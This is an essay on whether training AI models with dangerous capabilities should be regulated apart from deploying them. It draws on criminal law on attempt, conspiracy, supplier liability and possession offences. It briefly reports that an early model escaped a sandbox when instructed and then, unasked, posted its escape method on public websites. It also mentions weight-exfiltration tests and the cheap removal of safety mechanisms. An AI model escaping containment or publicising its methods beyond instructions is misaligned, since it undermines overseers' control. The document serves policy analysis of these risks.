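# Should training an AI model with a dangerous capability be regulated apart from deploying it?

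## What training, capability and deployment mean, and what is being asked

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, plus the software that runs them. A developer sets those numbers in a training run, a computation that can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. Anyone with a copy of the finished file can then run the model. Most technology law applies later, when a company sells a product or somebody uses it. Some researchers and lawmakers want legal duties to begin when training produces a model able to do serious harm, such as breaking into defended computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. They want these duties to apply even if the company keeps the model to itself. Criminal law has long faced a similar question about when to punish someone who has prepared a harm, or has the means to cause it, but has not yet caused it.

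### From training to release

Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026, illustrates the stages a model goes through. The first was pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous body of data. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the data for this model included public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Pre-training produces weights that hold a great deal of knowledge and skill but no settled way of behaving. Anthropic then gave the model further training, called post-training, meant to turn it into an assistant with values the company had written down.

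According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research by an international group of experts, improvements in general-purpose AI increasingly come from work done after the initial training, or pre-training. The experts include in this work letting a model use more computing power while it produces an answer, which does not change its weights. The end of pre-training is therefore not a reliable marker of when a model becomes dangerous, and what a model can do depends partly on how people run it.

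Mythos Preview also existed in several versions. Anthropic saved "snapshots" of the model at various points in training, and it used a "helpful only" version with no safeguards in some of its tests. Early signs suggested that the model would be unusually capable, so the company added a step it had not used before. For 24 hours it kept the first deployable version out of its agentic tools (software in which a model writes and runs code on a computer by itself) and let only a small group test it. Staff ran about a dozen checks in parallel, including attempts to get the model to steal its own weights. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and on 24 February 2026 Anthropic opened the model to wide internal use. The company later conceded that this testing had missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only once staff were working with the model.

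Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before the public heard of it. That is not unusual. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, put the equivalent period for OpenAI's GPT-4 at roughly six months, though they think it has since become shorter. Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview to outside testers, including government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, whose *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* records a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. On 7 April the company announced that it would not make the model generally available and instead offered access to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the partners.

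This history does not show when Anthropic first had a model that could break into networks. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported on 7 April what they had found "over the past month". This suggests that the company learned the extent of the ability mostly after its staff had begun to use the model. The ability must have emerged earlier, at some point in training that nobody recorded. A legal duty that began when a developer first had such a model could therefore apply before the developer knew that it did.

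### Capability, tendency and use

A capability is what a model can do when given a task and suitable tools. Carlini and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, measured one by giving two models a set of known flaws in the Firefox web browser and asking for working exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to attack. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous leading model, produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 and partly succeeded in 29 further attempts.

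A tendency is how likely the model is to do such a thing, either unprompted or because a user asks. Mythos Preview was more capable than Opus 4.6, but in adversarial tests it cooperated with misuse less than half as often, and Anthropic called it the best-aligned model it had trained. The company still judged the overall risk from misalignment to be higher than before, though very low, because of the model's greater capability and the new uses that came with it. One incident shows how capability and tendency combine. A simulated user told an early version to break out of a sandbox (a sealed-off computer) and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. It escaped because it was instructed to and posted the details because of a tendency, but a weaker model could not have done either.

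Use is a separate matter because it depends on who has access and what they want. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights. Fable 5.1 is open to the public, with safeguards that block risky requests in fields such as biology and computer security. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for people and organisations that the company has vetted. The same weights also run a service that scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs. Regulators can set different release conditions for each of the three, but if they regulate training, they have only one set of weights to consider and must decide before most of the facts about access and use exist.

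### What counts as deployment

Writers and legislators disagree about whether "deployment" includes use inside the company that developed the model. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object to "exclusively". Under that definition, Mythos Preview stopped being internally deployed once the partners had it, even though Anthropic's staff could go on using it for the same work. Charnock and colleagues instead count a model as internally deployed if the developer uses it for work that materially shapes its own research, development or infrastructure, regardless of who else has access.

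Stix and colleagues also read more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, and found that "deploy" could usually be read to cover more than public release. California has since defined the word narrowly. As Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses "deploy" only for making a model available to a third party and covers internal use in separate provisions. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have restricted internal use further. It would have barred a developer from using a model for almost anything beyond training and reasonable evaluation if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

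The date on which duties begin depends on how a law defines deployment. When Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for ordinary coding work on 24 February, that was internal deployment as Stix and colleagues use the term, and it was the sort of use SB 1047 was meant to cover. Under SB 53's definition, the company deployed the model only when it gave outsiders access to use it, which happened no later than 7 April. Better drafting would probably remove only some of this uncertainty. Kwon and Casper point out that a model helping to write its successor's code is doing useful work and being tested at the same time, and that a company can gradually move from experimenting with a model to relying on it without ever making what looks like a decision to deploy.

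In what follows, deployment covers both release to outsiders and internal use.

### The question, and five kinds of duty

The question is whether a developer should owe legal duties because it is training, or has trained, a model with a dangerous capability, even if it never deploys the model internally or externally. Someone who answers no can still want strict rules on internal use. The two positions may also differ little in practice, since Mythos Preview went from its first deployable version to wide internal use in about a day. The case for a separate duty on training must rest on what can go wrong before deployment, such as theft of the weights or an accident during testing, and on precautions that a developer must have ready before training starts.

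Much also depends on which duty the regulation imposes. The lightest is notice, which requires the developer to tell a public authority that it plans a certain kind of training run or has finished one. A testing duty requires the developer to check for particular capabilities at set points during or after the run. A security duty requires it to protect the weights from theft and limit which employees can access them. Under a licensing rule, the developer may not start without permission, which the authority can refuse or grant with conditions. A prohibition bans the training, or keeping the resulting weights, and the developer cannot apply for an exemption.

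These can overlap in one statute. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 1047 would have required developers to have safety and security protocols in place before they began training, and to build in a way to shut the model down. It would not have required them to get permission to train.

They also require different amounts of foresight. A developer can give notice based on facts it already has, such as the size of the planned training run (if the statute names a figure, lawyers call it a compute threshold). To obey a ban on training models with a certain capability, the developer has to predict what the model will be able to do.

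Few of these duties need criminal penalties, because an authority can enforce notice, testing and security with fines and orders. For rules on internal use, Kwon and Casper suggest fines scaled to a company's revenue, a bar on external release until the developer shows that it complies internally, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent what their systems can do. A prohibition is the most likely of the five to carry a criminal penalty, and legislators might also want a criminal penalty for training without a licence.

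Criminal law is still useful for testing the reasons for regulating training. A conviction brings public blame and possibly prison, so judges and scholars have had to explain with some care what justifies punishing people before any harm has happened. A reason strong enough to justify such punishment will usually also justify a lighter duty, such as requiring a company to fill in a form, but a reason too weak to justify imprisoning an engineer may still be enough for the lighter duty.

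### Four developers

In criminal law, the conduct element of an offence is what the accused must have done or failed to do, such as carrying a weapon or running a particular computation. The fault element is the state of mind that must go with the conduct: intention, knowledge, recklessness (knowingly taking an unjustified risk) or, for some offences, negligence (falling below the standard of a reasonable person).

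Suppose four developers each end up with a model that can break into defended networks, and none has yet used it against anyone or let anyone else have it.

The attacker trains its model to break into other people's networks, so both the conduct and the bad purpose are present from the first day of training. A law that applies only on release will never apply to this developer, because it does not intend to sell anything.

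The defender trains a model to find flaws in software so that the owners can repair them. Its training run might be identical to the attacker's. Carlini and colleagues write that the improvements which made Mythos Preview much better at patching vulnerabilities also made it much better at exploiting them, so the defender cannot simply train a model to patch without also teaching it to exploit. The defender also cannot claim to be unaware of the ability, since it set out to build it. Only its purpose distinguishes it from the attacker, and a court or regulator would have to infer that purpose from records, customers and behaviour.

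The generalist trains a model for ordinary commercial work and discovers afterwards that it can break into networks. This is close to what happened at Anthropic, where Carlini and colleagues say that nobody explicitly trained Mythos Preview to hack and that the skill followed from general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The generalist does not intend this result when the run begins, but it knows about the capability once the test results arrive, and it still has the weights. A charge of making the model might fail for lack of fault, while an offence of keeping it would force the developer to choose between breaking the law and deleting an expensive and mostly harmless product. But a company that began a similar run at the end of 2026, with Mythos Preview and its successors on the public record, would have trouble claiming that it had never considered the risk, and the question of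 recklessness would then arise.

The tuner downloads weights that another company has published and trains them a little further, at small expense, until the model can break into networks. Somebody else did nearly all of the computation, and the tuner may be one person with rented chips. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an essay from earlier in the debate by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, cites experiments in which researchers removed a model's safety mechanisms for as little as $200. Removing a model's habit of refusing changes its tendency, but the capability was already there. Teaching a model something it could not do before may cost much more, although this has become more plausible as a growing share of progress comes from post-training. The distinction matters for the tuner's legal position. If the published model could already break into networks but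 refused to, the company that published it created the dangerous capability, and the tuner only removed the refusal.

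## Preparation, attempt and conspiracy in criminal law

None of the four developers has harmed anybody yet. Courts can sometemes convict people at that stage of what lawyers call inchoate offences. The main ones are attempt, conspiracy and incitement, which means encouraging somebody else to commit a crime. Each must be tied to another offence, as in attempted murder or conspiracy to rob. Somebody who prepares for a crime alone and goes no further has usually committed no offence.

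### Why preparation is usually free

In a consultation paper on these offences, Ireland's Law Reform Commission (2008) gives two reasons for convicting people before any harm occurs. The first is that a gunman who shoots to kill and misses is as much to blame as one who hits. The second is that the police should be able to step in early without losing the chance to prosecute. The Commission thinks neither reason is enough by itself, because blame alone would allow the state to punish wicked wishes, and a state concerned only with prevention would have to think seriously about punishing people who leave their own bicycles unlocked in the street.

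Many people also form a criminal intention and never act on it. A man who has bought a rope for a crime can still decide not to use it, but he has less reason to stop if the purchase has already made him a criminal.

Preparation is also poor evidence of intention, because people with innocent aims do most of the same things as people preparing for a crime. Sir John Salmond, a New Zealand judge, wanted courts to convict of attempt only if the act by itself, without any confession, showed the criminal purpose. The jurist Glanville Williams answered with the example of a man found kneeling beside a stack of corn with a pipe in his mouth and matches in his hand. He might be about to burn the stack or to smoke, and under Salmond's rule he would go free even if other evidence proved that he meant to start a fire. New Zealand abolished the rule by statute in 1961. It is still hard to infer intention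 from preparation, especially with training runs, because an attacker and a defender may run exactly the same computation.

The other consideration is liberty. Williams himself would have punished any act, however remote from the crime, done with a fixed intention of committing it. The Law Reform Commission objects that a man who meant to kill his wife would then be guilty of attempted murder as soon as he looked up methods of strangling on the internet. The police could not enforce such a broad law evenly and would have to choose whom to pursue. *Inchoate Offenses*, a casebook chapter from the American legal education publisher CALI, warns that such discretion allows racial discrimination, though few researchers have collected data on it.

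A frontier training run is a bigger commitment than buying a rope. It takes months and a great deal of money, and it leaves records. Abandoning the plan also does less good, because the weights still exist afterwards and a thief can copy them. But the computation is little evidence of its purpose, just as carrying matches is little evidence of whether someone plans to smoke or commit arson. Most of the people whose liberty is at stake are also doing lawful work.

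### Where preparation becomes an attempt

Under England's Criminal Attempts Act 1981, a person commits an attempt by doing an act that is "more than merely preparatory" to an offence, with intent to commit it. A person can be guilty even if the facts made the crime impossible, as when a pickpocket reaches into an empty pocket. The jury decides whether the act went far enough. Parliament gave jurors little help with that question, as the legal scholar Ian Dennis complained in the early 1980s.

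In *R v Geddes* (1996), a man got into a boys' school and waited in a lavatory cubicle with rope, masking tape and a large knife in his rucksack. A jury convicted him of attempted false imprisonment. The Court of Appeal accepted that his intention was clear but quashed the conviction because he had not approached or spoken to any pupil, though he had equipped himself and was in a position to commit the crime.

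*R v Campbell*, decided a few years earlier, had a similar outcome. Police arrested a man outside a post office he was about to rob. He was carrying sunglasses, a fake gun and a threatening note. The Court of Appeal ruled that he could not be guilty of attempted robbery because he had not yet gone in. The Law Reform Commission points out that nothing in the statute required him to have entered the building. In *R v Tosti*, by contrast, the same court upheld convictions for attempted burglary against men who had only examined the padlock on a barn, with metal-cutting equipment hidden in a hedge nearby.

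In the later case of *The Queen v Michael Anthony Stone* (2011), the Court of Appeal in Northern Ireland applied an English-style test to a plan with several stages. The accused had entered Northern Ireland's parliament building with knives and home-made bombs, meaning to kill two politicians. He lit the fuse of a bomb intended as a diversion, but guards overpowered him in the entrance hall, about 40 metres from the debating chamber. The court upheld his convictions for attempted murder. It rejected the idea that an attempt requires the last act before the crime and asked, as the judges in *Geddes* had, whether he had moved from planning and preparation to carrying out the plan. It held that lighting the fuse was enough, and did not decide whether anything he had done earlier would have been.

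American law has largely moved to a different test. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute drafted for state legislatures to copy, requires a "substantial step" towards the crime, and the step must strongly corroborate the criminal purpose. The test focuses on what the accused has already done and what it proves about him, rather than on how much he had left to do. The Code's examples include lying in wait for a victim, scouting the intended location, entering a building unlawfully, and possessing materials specially designed for the crime.

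The Code's drafters included "searching out" a victim in their list to reverse the result of *People v. Rizzo* (1927). In that case, four men drove around the Bronx for hours looking for a man carrying a payroll they meant to steal, and the police arrested them before they found him. The New York Court of Appeals praised the police for preventing a serious crime but reversed the conviction for attempted robbery, because the men had not found anyone to rob and so had not come close enough to committing the robbery. Campbell would also be at risk of conviction under the Code, and Geddes's trespass in the school fits the example of unlawful entry.

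The American test can require very little. In *United States v. Mandujano* (1974), reprinted in *Inchoate Offenses*, a man took $650 from an undercover officer in a Texas bar, left to fetch heroin, failed to find his supplier and returned the money. A federal appeals court held that taking the money was a substantial step and upheld his fifteen-year sentence.

An English court would probably treat the attacker's training run as preparation. The company has made a tool, much as Geddes had packed a rucksack, but has not yet used it against anyone's network. The attempt would begin later, perhaps when the model first tried to get into a system. Proof of a bad purpose would not make it begin sooner. According to a textbook update (Oxford University Press, 2018), a New Zealand court held that even clear intention does not turn mere preparation into an attempt, though it can help a court decide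 which of the two an act is. In a state that follows the Model Penal Code, a prosecutor could argue that the weights are material specially designed for a crime. Messages between staff or a list of targets might persuade a jury, and the attacker could then be guilty of attempt months earlier than in England.

The defender and the generalist are safe under both tests, however capable their models are. Attempt requires intention, even where a person can commit the full crime recklessly. Irish law, for example, has an offence of recklessly endangering others, but nobody can be guilty of attempting it without intending to create the danger. Lawyers also treat a result as intended if a person does not want it but knows it is practically certain, such as the deaths of the passengers when somebody blows up an aircraft for the insurance money. The generalist may know that its model could help someone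 break into networks, but it does not know that this is practically certain, and knowing of a risk, even a large one, is not intention. The tuner's position depends entirely on what it wants the model for.

### Preparing acts of terrorism

Parliament made a large exception for terrorism. Section 5 of the *Terrorism Act 2006* makes it an offence to engage in "any conduct in preparation" for acts of terrorism, with the intention of committing them or helping somebody else to do so. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. According to the government's explanatory notes to the Act, attempt did not cover merely preparatory acts, conspiracy required an agreement, and both required a specific offence. Section 5 covers preparatory acts and requires neither an agreement nor a specific offence. A person who has the required intention and holds items that might be useful for terrorism is guilty even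 if he cannot use them yet and has no particular attack in mind.

Section 5 applies at this early stage, but the prosecution must prove intention; recklessness is not enough. Buying fertiliser, renting a van and running a computation are ordinary acts, and each becomes a serious crime under section 5 only because of what the person intends to do next.

That puts great weight on intention, which prosecutors usually have to infer. In the Oxford doctoral thesis *Criminalising Pre-Inchoate Terrorism-Related Offences*, Florence Lee notes that courts often infer it from what the accused did. The more ordinary the preparation, the less it can support the inference, and the more the case depends on the accused's messages, reading matter and associates. Some scholars Lee discusses fear that such offences come close to punishing thought. Others object that section 5 covers an intention to commit any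 act of terrorism, and that courts impose very long sentences for preparation that harmed nobody.

Lee traces these offences to a precautionary logic, in which governments legislate widely to make uncertain but catastrophic harms less likely. People who want to regulate AI training often reason this way. Lee also reports an argument by the legal theorist Claire Finkelstein that imposing a risk on people already harms them, because it reduces their chance of a safe life. If Finkelstein is right, a developer that trains a dangerous model and stores it insecurely harms the people it puts at risk, even if nobody steals the model. That argument supports a duty to store the model securely, whatever the developer's purpose, but it does not establish the intention that section 5 requires.

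*Inchoate criminality* (2019), a chapter by the legal scholar Andrew Cornford, examines concerns that offences which apply before harm occurs punish people who do not deserve it, restrict liberty too much and address problems better left to other kinds of law. Cornford advises legislators to be cautious but finds no case for rejecting all such offences. An offence that requires proof of a plan to cause mass harm is probably the easiest of these to defend.

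If the attacker is planning terrorism, section 5 applies from the first day of training, or from the day it orders the chips. The British definition of terrorism includes serious disruption of an electronic system, but only if the aim is both to influence a government or intimidate the public and to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. It does not cover an attacker that wants ransom money. Parliament could remove that limit for AI by making it an offence to train a model in preparation for any large attack, whatever the motive. If the developer is a company, prosecutors would still have to prove intention on the part of somebody senior enough for the court to attribute that intention to the company. The offence would not cover the defender, the generalist or the tuner without a criminal plan, although a thief could do as much damage with their weights as with the attacker's.

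### Agreements to commit a crime

The conduct element of conspiracy is an agreement between at least two people, and nobody needs to have begun carrying it out. The object of the agreement must be unlawful. Under the classic English formula of 1832, it must be an unlawful act, or a lawful act by unlawful means. Under the statute that now governs most conspiracies in England, the parties must agree on conduct that will necessarily involve a crime if they carry it out as they intend. Many American statutes also require an overt act, but a very small one is enough. Rizzo and his companions had plainly agreed to rob somebody and had set out to do it, so a charge of conspiracy would not have depended on whether they found their intended victim.

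Two people can commit a crime by planning together what either could legally plan alone. The Law Reform Commission recognises that this needs special justification, since a law concerned only with the steps that lead to crime would treat the lone planner the same way. The usual justification is that groups are more dangerous. Conspirators replace their obligation to obey the law with an obligation to each other, which makes it harder to back out, and a gang can divide the work and commit larger crimes than any member could alone.

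Both arguments apply to a big training run, which needs many specialists and a lot of money. But every additional engineer is a possible witness, and an employee can resign or go to the police at less personal risk than a gang member. Groups are probably most dangerous when they are small and committed, like a team that could fine-tune a published model.

Conspiracy also has a poor reputation among scholars, who have called it the prosecutor's "darling", partly because it relaxes the rule against hearsay evidence. When Ireland's Law Reform Commission reviewed the offence, it could still cover agreements to do things that were unlawful but not criminal. The Commission provisionally recommended limiting it to agreements to commit crimes. Under its proposals, conspirators would still be liable for a crime they accepted as a side effect of their plan, and later withdrawal would not be a defence.

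In England, conspiracy is the first doctrine to apply to the attacker if the motive is money. The attacker's staff become guilty when they agree to break into other people's networks, even if they have not yet trained anything or chosen a victim. A lone attacker is not guilty of conspiracy, having nobody to agree with. The defender's engineers have agreed to look for flaws with the owners' permission, and the generalist's engineers have agreed to build a commercial product. Neither group has agreed to commit a crime, and training the model is not in itself unlawful. A tuner who works with friends out of curiosity has not agreed to commit a crime either.

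### Suppliers, and firms that rent out computing

Many developers train on chips they don't own. Whether the chips' owner shares liability for a customer's crime depends on old law about shopkeepers and wholesalers, and two American cases cover most of that law.

In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), a drug wholesaler in Buffalo had for years sold morphine by post to a doctor in a small town in South Carolina, who passed it on illegally. Federal officials had told the company that an average doctor needed only a few hundred tablets a year, but it sent this one thousands a month and offered discounts for large orders. The Supreme Court upheld the company's conviction for conspiracy. Three years earlier, the same court had cleared suppliers who sold sugar and yeast to illegal distillers. It distinguished the cases because morphine, unlike ordinary goods such as sugar, is restricted and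 has an obvious capacity for harm, so a seller who supplies such quantities has much more reason to know what the buyer is doing. Conviction still required intention as well as knowledge, but the jury could infer intention from the company's promotion of large sales to such a customer.

In *People v. Lauria* (1967), by contrast, a California appeals court held that the owner of a telephone answering service had not conspired with customers he knew were prostitutes, because he did not intend to further their business. The court said a jury might infer intent from knowledge if the supplier charges inflated prices for the illegal use, if the goods or services have no lawful use, or if the amount sold far exceeds any lawful demand. It added that for very serious crimes, such as extorting a ransom, knowledge alone might be enough.

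A firm that rents out computing is closer to the seller of sugar than to the seller of morphine. Its product has many lawful uses, it charges all customers about the same price, and very large orders are normal for AI companies. On Lauria's facts, it would not be liable even if it knew that some customers committed minor offences. It could be liable if it learned that the attacker was training a model to extort money from hospitals and kept renting out the computing, because the Californian court thought knowledge might be enough for that kind of crime.

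English prosecutors can use the broader offences in sections 44 to 46 of the *Serious Crime Act 2007*, which replaced the old offence of incitement. All three sections require an act capable of encouraging or assisting a crime, whether or not anyone goes on to commit it. Under section 44, the supplier must intend to encourage or assist, and foreseeing the result is not enough, according to the government's notes to the Act. Under section 45, the supplier need only believe that the crime will be committed and that the act will help. Section 46 covers a supplier who believes that one or more of several crimes will follow but does not know which. In *R v Sadique and Hussain* (2011), the Court of Appeal rejected the argument that section 46 was too vague to be compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights.

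A supplier's belief counts under section 45 even if it is conditional, which matters for training because the results are uncertain. A computing firm could be guilty if it believed that its customer would attack a bank provided the model turned out to be good enough. The maximum penalty is generally the same as for the crime the supplier expected.

But belief is more than suspicion. A firm with thousands of customers can be nearly certain that a few are fraudsters without believing that any particular customer is one, and it is doubtful whether sections 45 and 46 cover that kind of statistical knowledge. The *Serious Crime Act* also gives a defence to suppliers who acted reasonably in the circumstances. The burden of proof is reversed, so the accused has to prove the defence, whereas normally the prosecution would have to disprove it. The court considers, among other things, how serious the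 expected crime was and what purpose the supplier claims to have had.

The company that published the weights the tuner downloaded is also a supplier. If it released a model that could break into networks, believing that strangers would use it to do so, section 46 might in principle apply, and the outcome would probably depend on whether the release was reasonable. That liability would come from the release, since a company that trained the same model and kept it secure would not have supplied it to anyone.

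All the offences in this part of the law depend on a crime that somebody intends or expects, and training a dangerous model is not yet such a crime. A computing firm could therefore rent chips to the defender, the generalist and the curious tuner without risking liability under these rules, even if it knew exactly what their models could do, as long as it did not believe that a crime would follow.

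### If training itself became an offence

A legislature could make it an offence to train a model with a dangerous capability, as a draft British bill on superintelligence proposes for some training. Unless the statute provided otherwise, attempt, conspiracy and assistance would then apply to that offence much as they apply to theft. Three managers who agreed in March to start a forbidden training run in September would be guilty of conspiracy in March, before any training had begun. A computing firm that rented them the chips, knowing what the run was for, would be guilty of assisting.

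The Law Reform Commission is uneasy about adding one early offence to another in this way. Carrying a knife in public harms nobody, but the law forbids it because it may lead to harm. An agreement to carry a knife is one step further from that harm. The Commission's extreme example is from British terrorism law, under which a person may commit an offence by publishing something that some readers would take as indirect encouragement to assist someone to prepare to train to threaten violence against property. A forbidden training run would be at least as remote from harm as carrying a knife, because somebody must still use or steal the model before anyone suffers. An agreement to train would be even more remote.

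The objection concerns intention as well as distance from the harm. Conspiracy to murder requires an intention that somebody should die, which makes up for the absence of any harm. For conspiracy to carry out an unlicensed training run, an intention to carry out the run is enough. The law would still apply long before any harm occurred, but the prosecution would no longer have to prove the harmful intention that justified such early liability under section 5 of the *Terrorism Act*.

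The Law Reform Commission also argues that some vagueness is acceptable in the law of conspiracy and attempt, since nobody has a legitimate interest in knowing exactly how far they may go in planning a bank robbery. AI companies do have a legitimate interest in planning training runs. They hold meetings about runs that they later change or abandon, and their staff would need to know at what point planning a run became a crime.

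How serious this is depends on what triggers the offence. Under the English conspiracy statute, at least two of the parties must intend or know the facts that make their plan criminal, even if the full offence does not require that knowledge. If the crime were training a model able to break into defended networks, the attacker and the defender would be conspirators, since both set out to build that ability. The generalist's staff would not be, as long as they did not know that their model would acquire it. If instead the crime were training above a compute threshold without a licence, the generalist's staff would know the relevant fact when they planned the run, and so would the firm renting them the chips. The tuner would commit no offence because its run would be below the threshold.

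The objection to stacking is fairly weak for a licensing offence with a clear numerical trigger, because anyone can find out whether the planned run needs a licence, and agreeing to go ahead without one is a deliberate decision to break the law. Prosecutors already bring conspiracy charges over drugs and firearms that nobody has yet used to hurt anyone. Acting at the stage of agreement is also practical, since a court can stop a run that has not started but may be unable to recover every copy of the weights later. The objection is much stronger against an offence defined by capability, especially in a country where recklessness about the result would be enough for conspiracy.

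Legislators can also limit how far early offences are stacked on one another. Under the *Criminal Attempts Act*, attempting to conspire is not an offence. Sections 45 and 46 of the *Serious Crime Act* do not cover assistance with a list of other early offences, and ministers can add to that list by order. Section 44 still applies to a person who intends to assist with one of them. A statute on training could exclude conspiracy altogether and let a regulator order developers to halt a planned run, reserving prosecution for those that disobeyed.

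## Offences of making and possessing dangerous things

Attempt and conspiracy require intent to commit a crime. Under other offences, a person can be guilty of making or keeping a gun, an explosive or a dangerous germ without planning to hurt anyone. A legislature that wanted to punish companies for holding dangerous models would probably start from one of these offences.

### What possession means

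In law, a person usually possesses something only if he controls it and knows that he has it. Lee explains that under the Model Penal Code, possession counts as an act if the holder knowingly obtained the thing, or was aware of controlling it for long enough to get rid of it. Once the generalist has its test results, it knows what it has and could delete the weights, so if it keeps them, it possesses them in the Code's sense.

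*Warner v Metropolitan Police Commissioner*, a British drugs case from the 1960s, concerned how much the holder of a package must know about its contents. The accused said he thought a box of drugs contained scent. According to a report of the case put online by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2026), a person who has the right to open a package but does not look inside at the first opportunity should normally be treated as accepting what is in it, as should a person who suspected something was wrong and did not check. A person with no right to open the package is in a better position, which would help a firm that stores a customer's encrypted weights.

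The defence in *Warner* for someone who had no chance to open a parcel would not help a developer, which can test its own model at any time. But testing a model, unlike opening a parcel, can miss some of what it can do, as seems to have happened at first with Mythos Preview. A court that applied *Warner* to AI would therefore have to decide how thoroughly the developer should have tested.

Making a thing and possessing it are separate offences even where one statute covers both. A developer finishes making a model when the training run ends, but possesses the weights for as long as it keeps them. Unlike a new training offence, a new possession offence could therefore cover models that companies trained before the law came into force, as well as copies held by a buyer or a thief.

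### Four versions of the offence

British firearms law has the simplest offence of this kind. According to vLex's *Criminal Offences Relating to Firearms*, the prosecution has to prove only that the accused had the gun and that the law classifies it as the relevant kind of firearm. It does not have to show that he fired it, took it out in public or meant to do anything with it. In *R v Howells* (1977), the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of a man who believed his gun was an antique, which would not have needed a certificate.

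An offence of possession with intent is much narrower. The American statute on biological weapons, which ASPR's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2013) sets out, makes it a crime to knowingly develop, acquire or possess a biological agent "for use as a weapon", with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. As in section 5 of the *Terrorism Act 2006*, the holder's purpose makes the conduct criminal.

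Where legislators expect a bad purpose to be hard to prove, they sometimes require only reasonable suspicion of it. Section 57 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* makes it an offence to possess an article in circumstances that give rise to a reasonable suspicion that its purpose is connected with terrorism. The maximum sentence is 15 years. Almost anything can be an article, including a notebook or a bag of fertiliser. If a man with a lot of fertiliser produces some evidence that he is a gardener, the prosecution must disprove this beyond reasonable doubt. It does not have to prove that he planned an attack. As Lee points out, it can disprove his claim by showing that his garden is neglected and he owns no tools.

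Section 58 of the same Act covers information "of a kind likely to be useful" to a terrorist, and depends on what a document contains rather than on suspicious circumstances. In *R v G; R v J*, the House of Lords held that the prosecution had to prove that the accused knew he had the document, controlled it and was aware of the kind of information in it, but not that he had a terrorist purpose (Mental Health Law Online, 2009). G, who was mentally ill, said he had collected his material to annoy prison officers. J had several hundred hours of recordings and several thousand pages on his laptop, iPod, phone and disks, according to the barristers' chambers 5KBW.

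The statute gives a defence of "reasonable excuse", which the Court of Appeal had previously taken to cover any purpose other than terrorism. The Lords disagreed, holding that a man who planned to use the information in a bank robbery would have an explanation for possessing it but not a reasonable excuse, and that G had no reasonable excuse either. Parliament has since provided that academic research and journalism are reasonable excuses. The Lords also held that section 58 does not cover everyday documents such as railway timetables, even if they would be useful to a terrorist.

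It is unclear whether a model's weights could be a "record" under section 58. The section covers electronic records, but nobody can read bomb-making instructions in a file of numbers. The instructions appear only when somebody runs the model and asks for them.

The last version, in the *Explosive Substances Act 1883*, makes possession an offence unless the holder has a lawful purpose. Parliament passed the Act in a hurry because it feared attacks by Irish nationalists. The prosecution must first prove circumstances that raise a reasonable suspicion that the accused did not have the explosive for "a lawful object". The accused must then prove, on the balance of probabilities, that he had it for a lawful object, and showing that he had no criminal plan is not enough. This is a true reverse burden, whereas section 57 requires the accused only to produce some evidence.

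The UK Supreme Court's *R v Copeland* (2020) concerned a 22-year-old with autism who had made about ten grams of a sensitive high explosive in his mother's garden shed in Coventry. He said a film about bomb disposal had made him curious and that he wanted to experiment. By three votes to two, the court held that experimentation and self-education can be lawful objects, and that he did not need a precise plan for using the explosive. But this defence could fail if he knew that his experiments would injure people or was reckless about whether they would. The majority distinguished *R v Riding* (2009), in which a man had built a pipe bomb to see whether he could, which he could have found out by filling it with sand instead of explosive.

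The majority also noted that the Act applies to chemistry teachers and commercial research laboratories. If prosecutors could establish reasonable suspicion, which the court called a fairly low hurdle, a company doing ordinary research would have to prove its purpose to a jury. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. Few prosecutors would bring such a case, but a company would have to rely on their judgment.

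### From banning use to banning possession

Biological weapons are the closest precedent for regulating AI before deployment, because governments first banned using them and only later banned having them. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. It did not prohibit making or stockpiling them, and many states reserved the right to reply in kind if an enemy used them first.

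The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, applies well before a weapon is used. Its members undertake never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" such weapons, and to destroy any they have or divert them to peaceful purposes. Each member must also prohibit the same conduct on its own territory, so the ban reaches companies and private individuals. The Convention does not provide for inspectors.

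The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention could not ban dangerous germs outright, because vaccine makers and hospitals need them. It covers any biological agent or toxin, but prohibits only types and quantities that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. A laboratory can keep a small amount of anthrax to test a vaccine, but it would have trouble justifying several hundred litres in a form suitable for spraying. Because the criterion does not depend on a list, it also covers organisms engineered after 1972.

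Congress put the Convention into American law in 1990 and stated that it did not mean to restrict peaceful research. The original offence covered only possession for use as a weapon. In October 2001 Congress added section 175(b), which punishes anyone who knowingly possesses a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that, in the circumstances, is "not reasonably justified" by a peaceful purpose such as genuine research (GovInfo, *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*). The Congressional Research Service's *Biological and Chemical Weapons* describes this as a broader prohibition than the one on weapons. Prosecutors do not have to prove a plan to hurt anybody, and the maximum sentence is correspondingly lower, at ten years.

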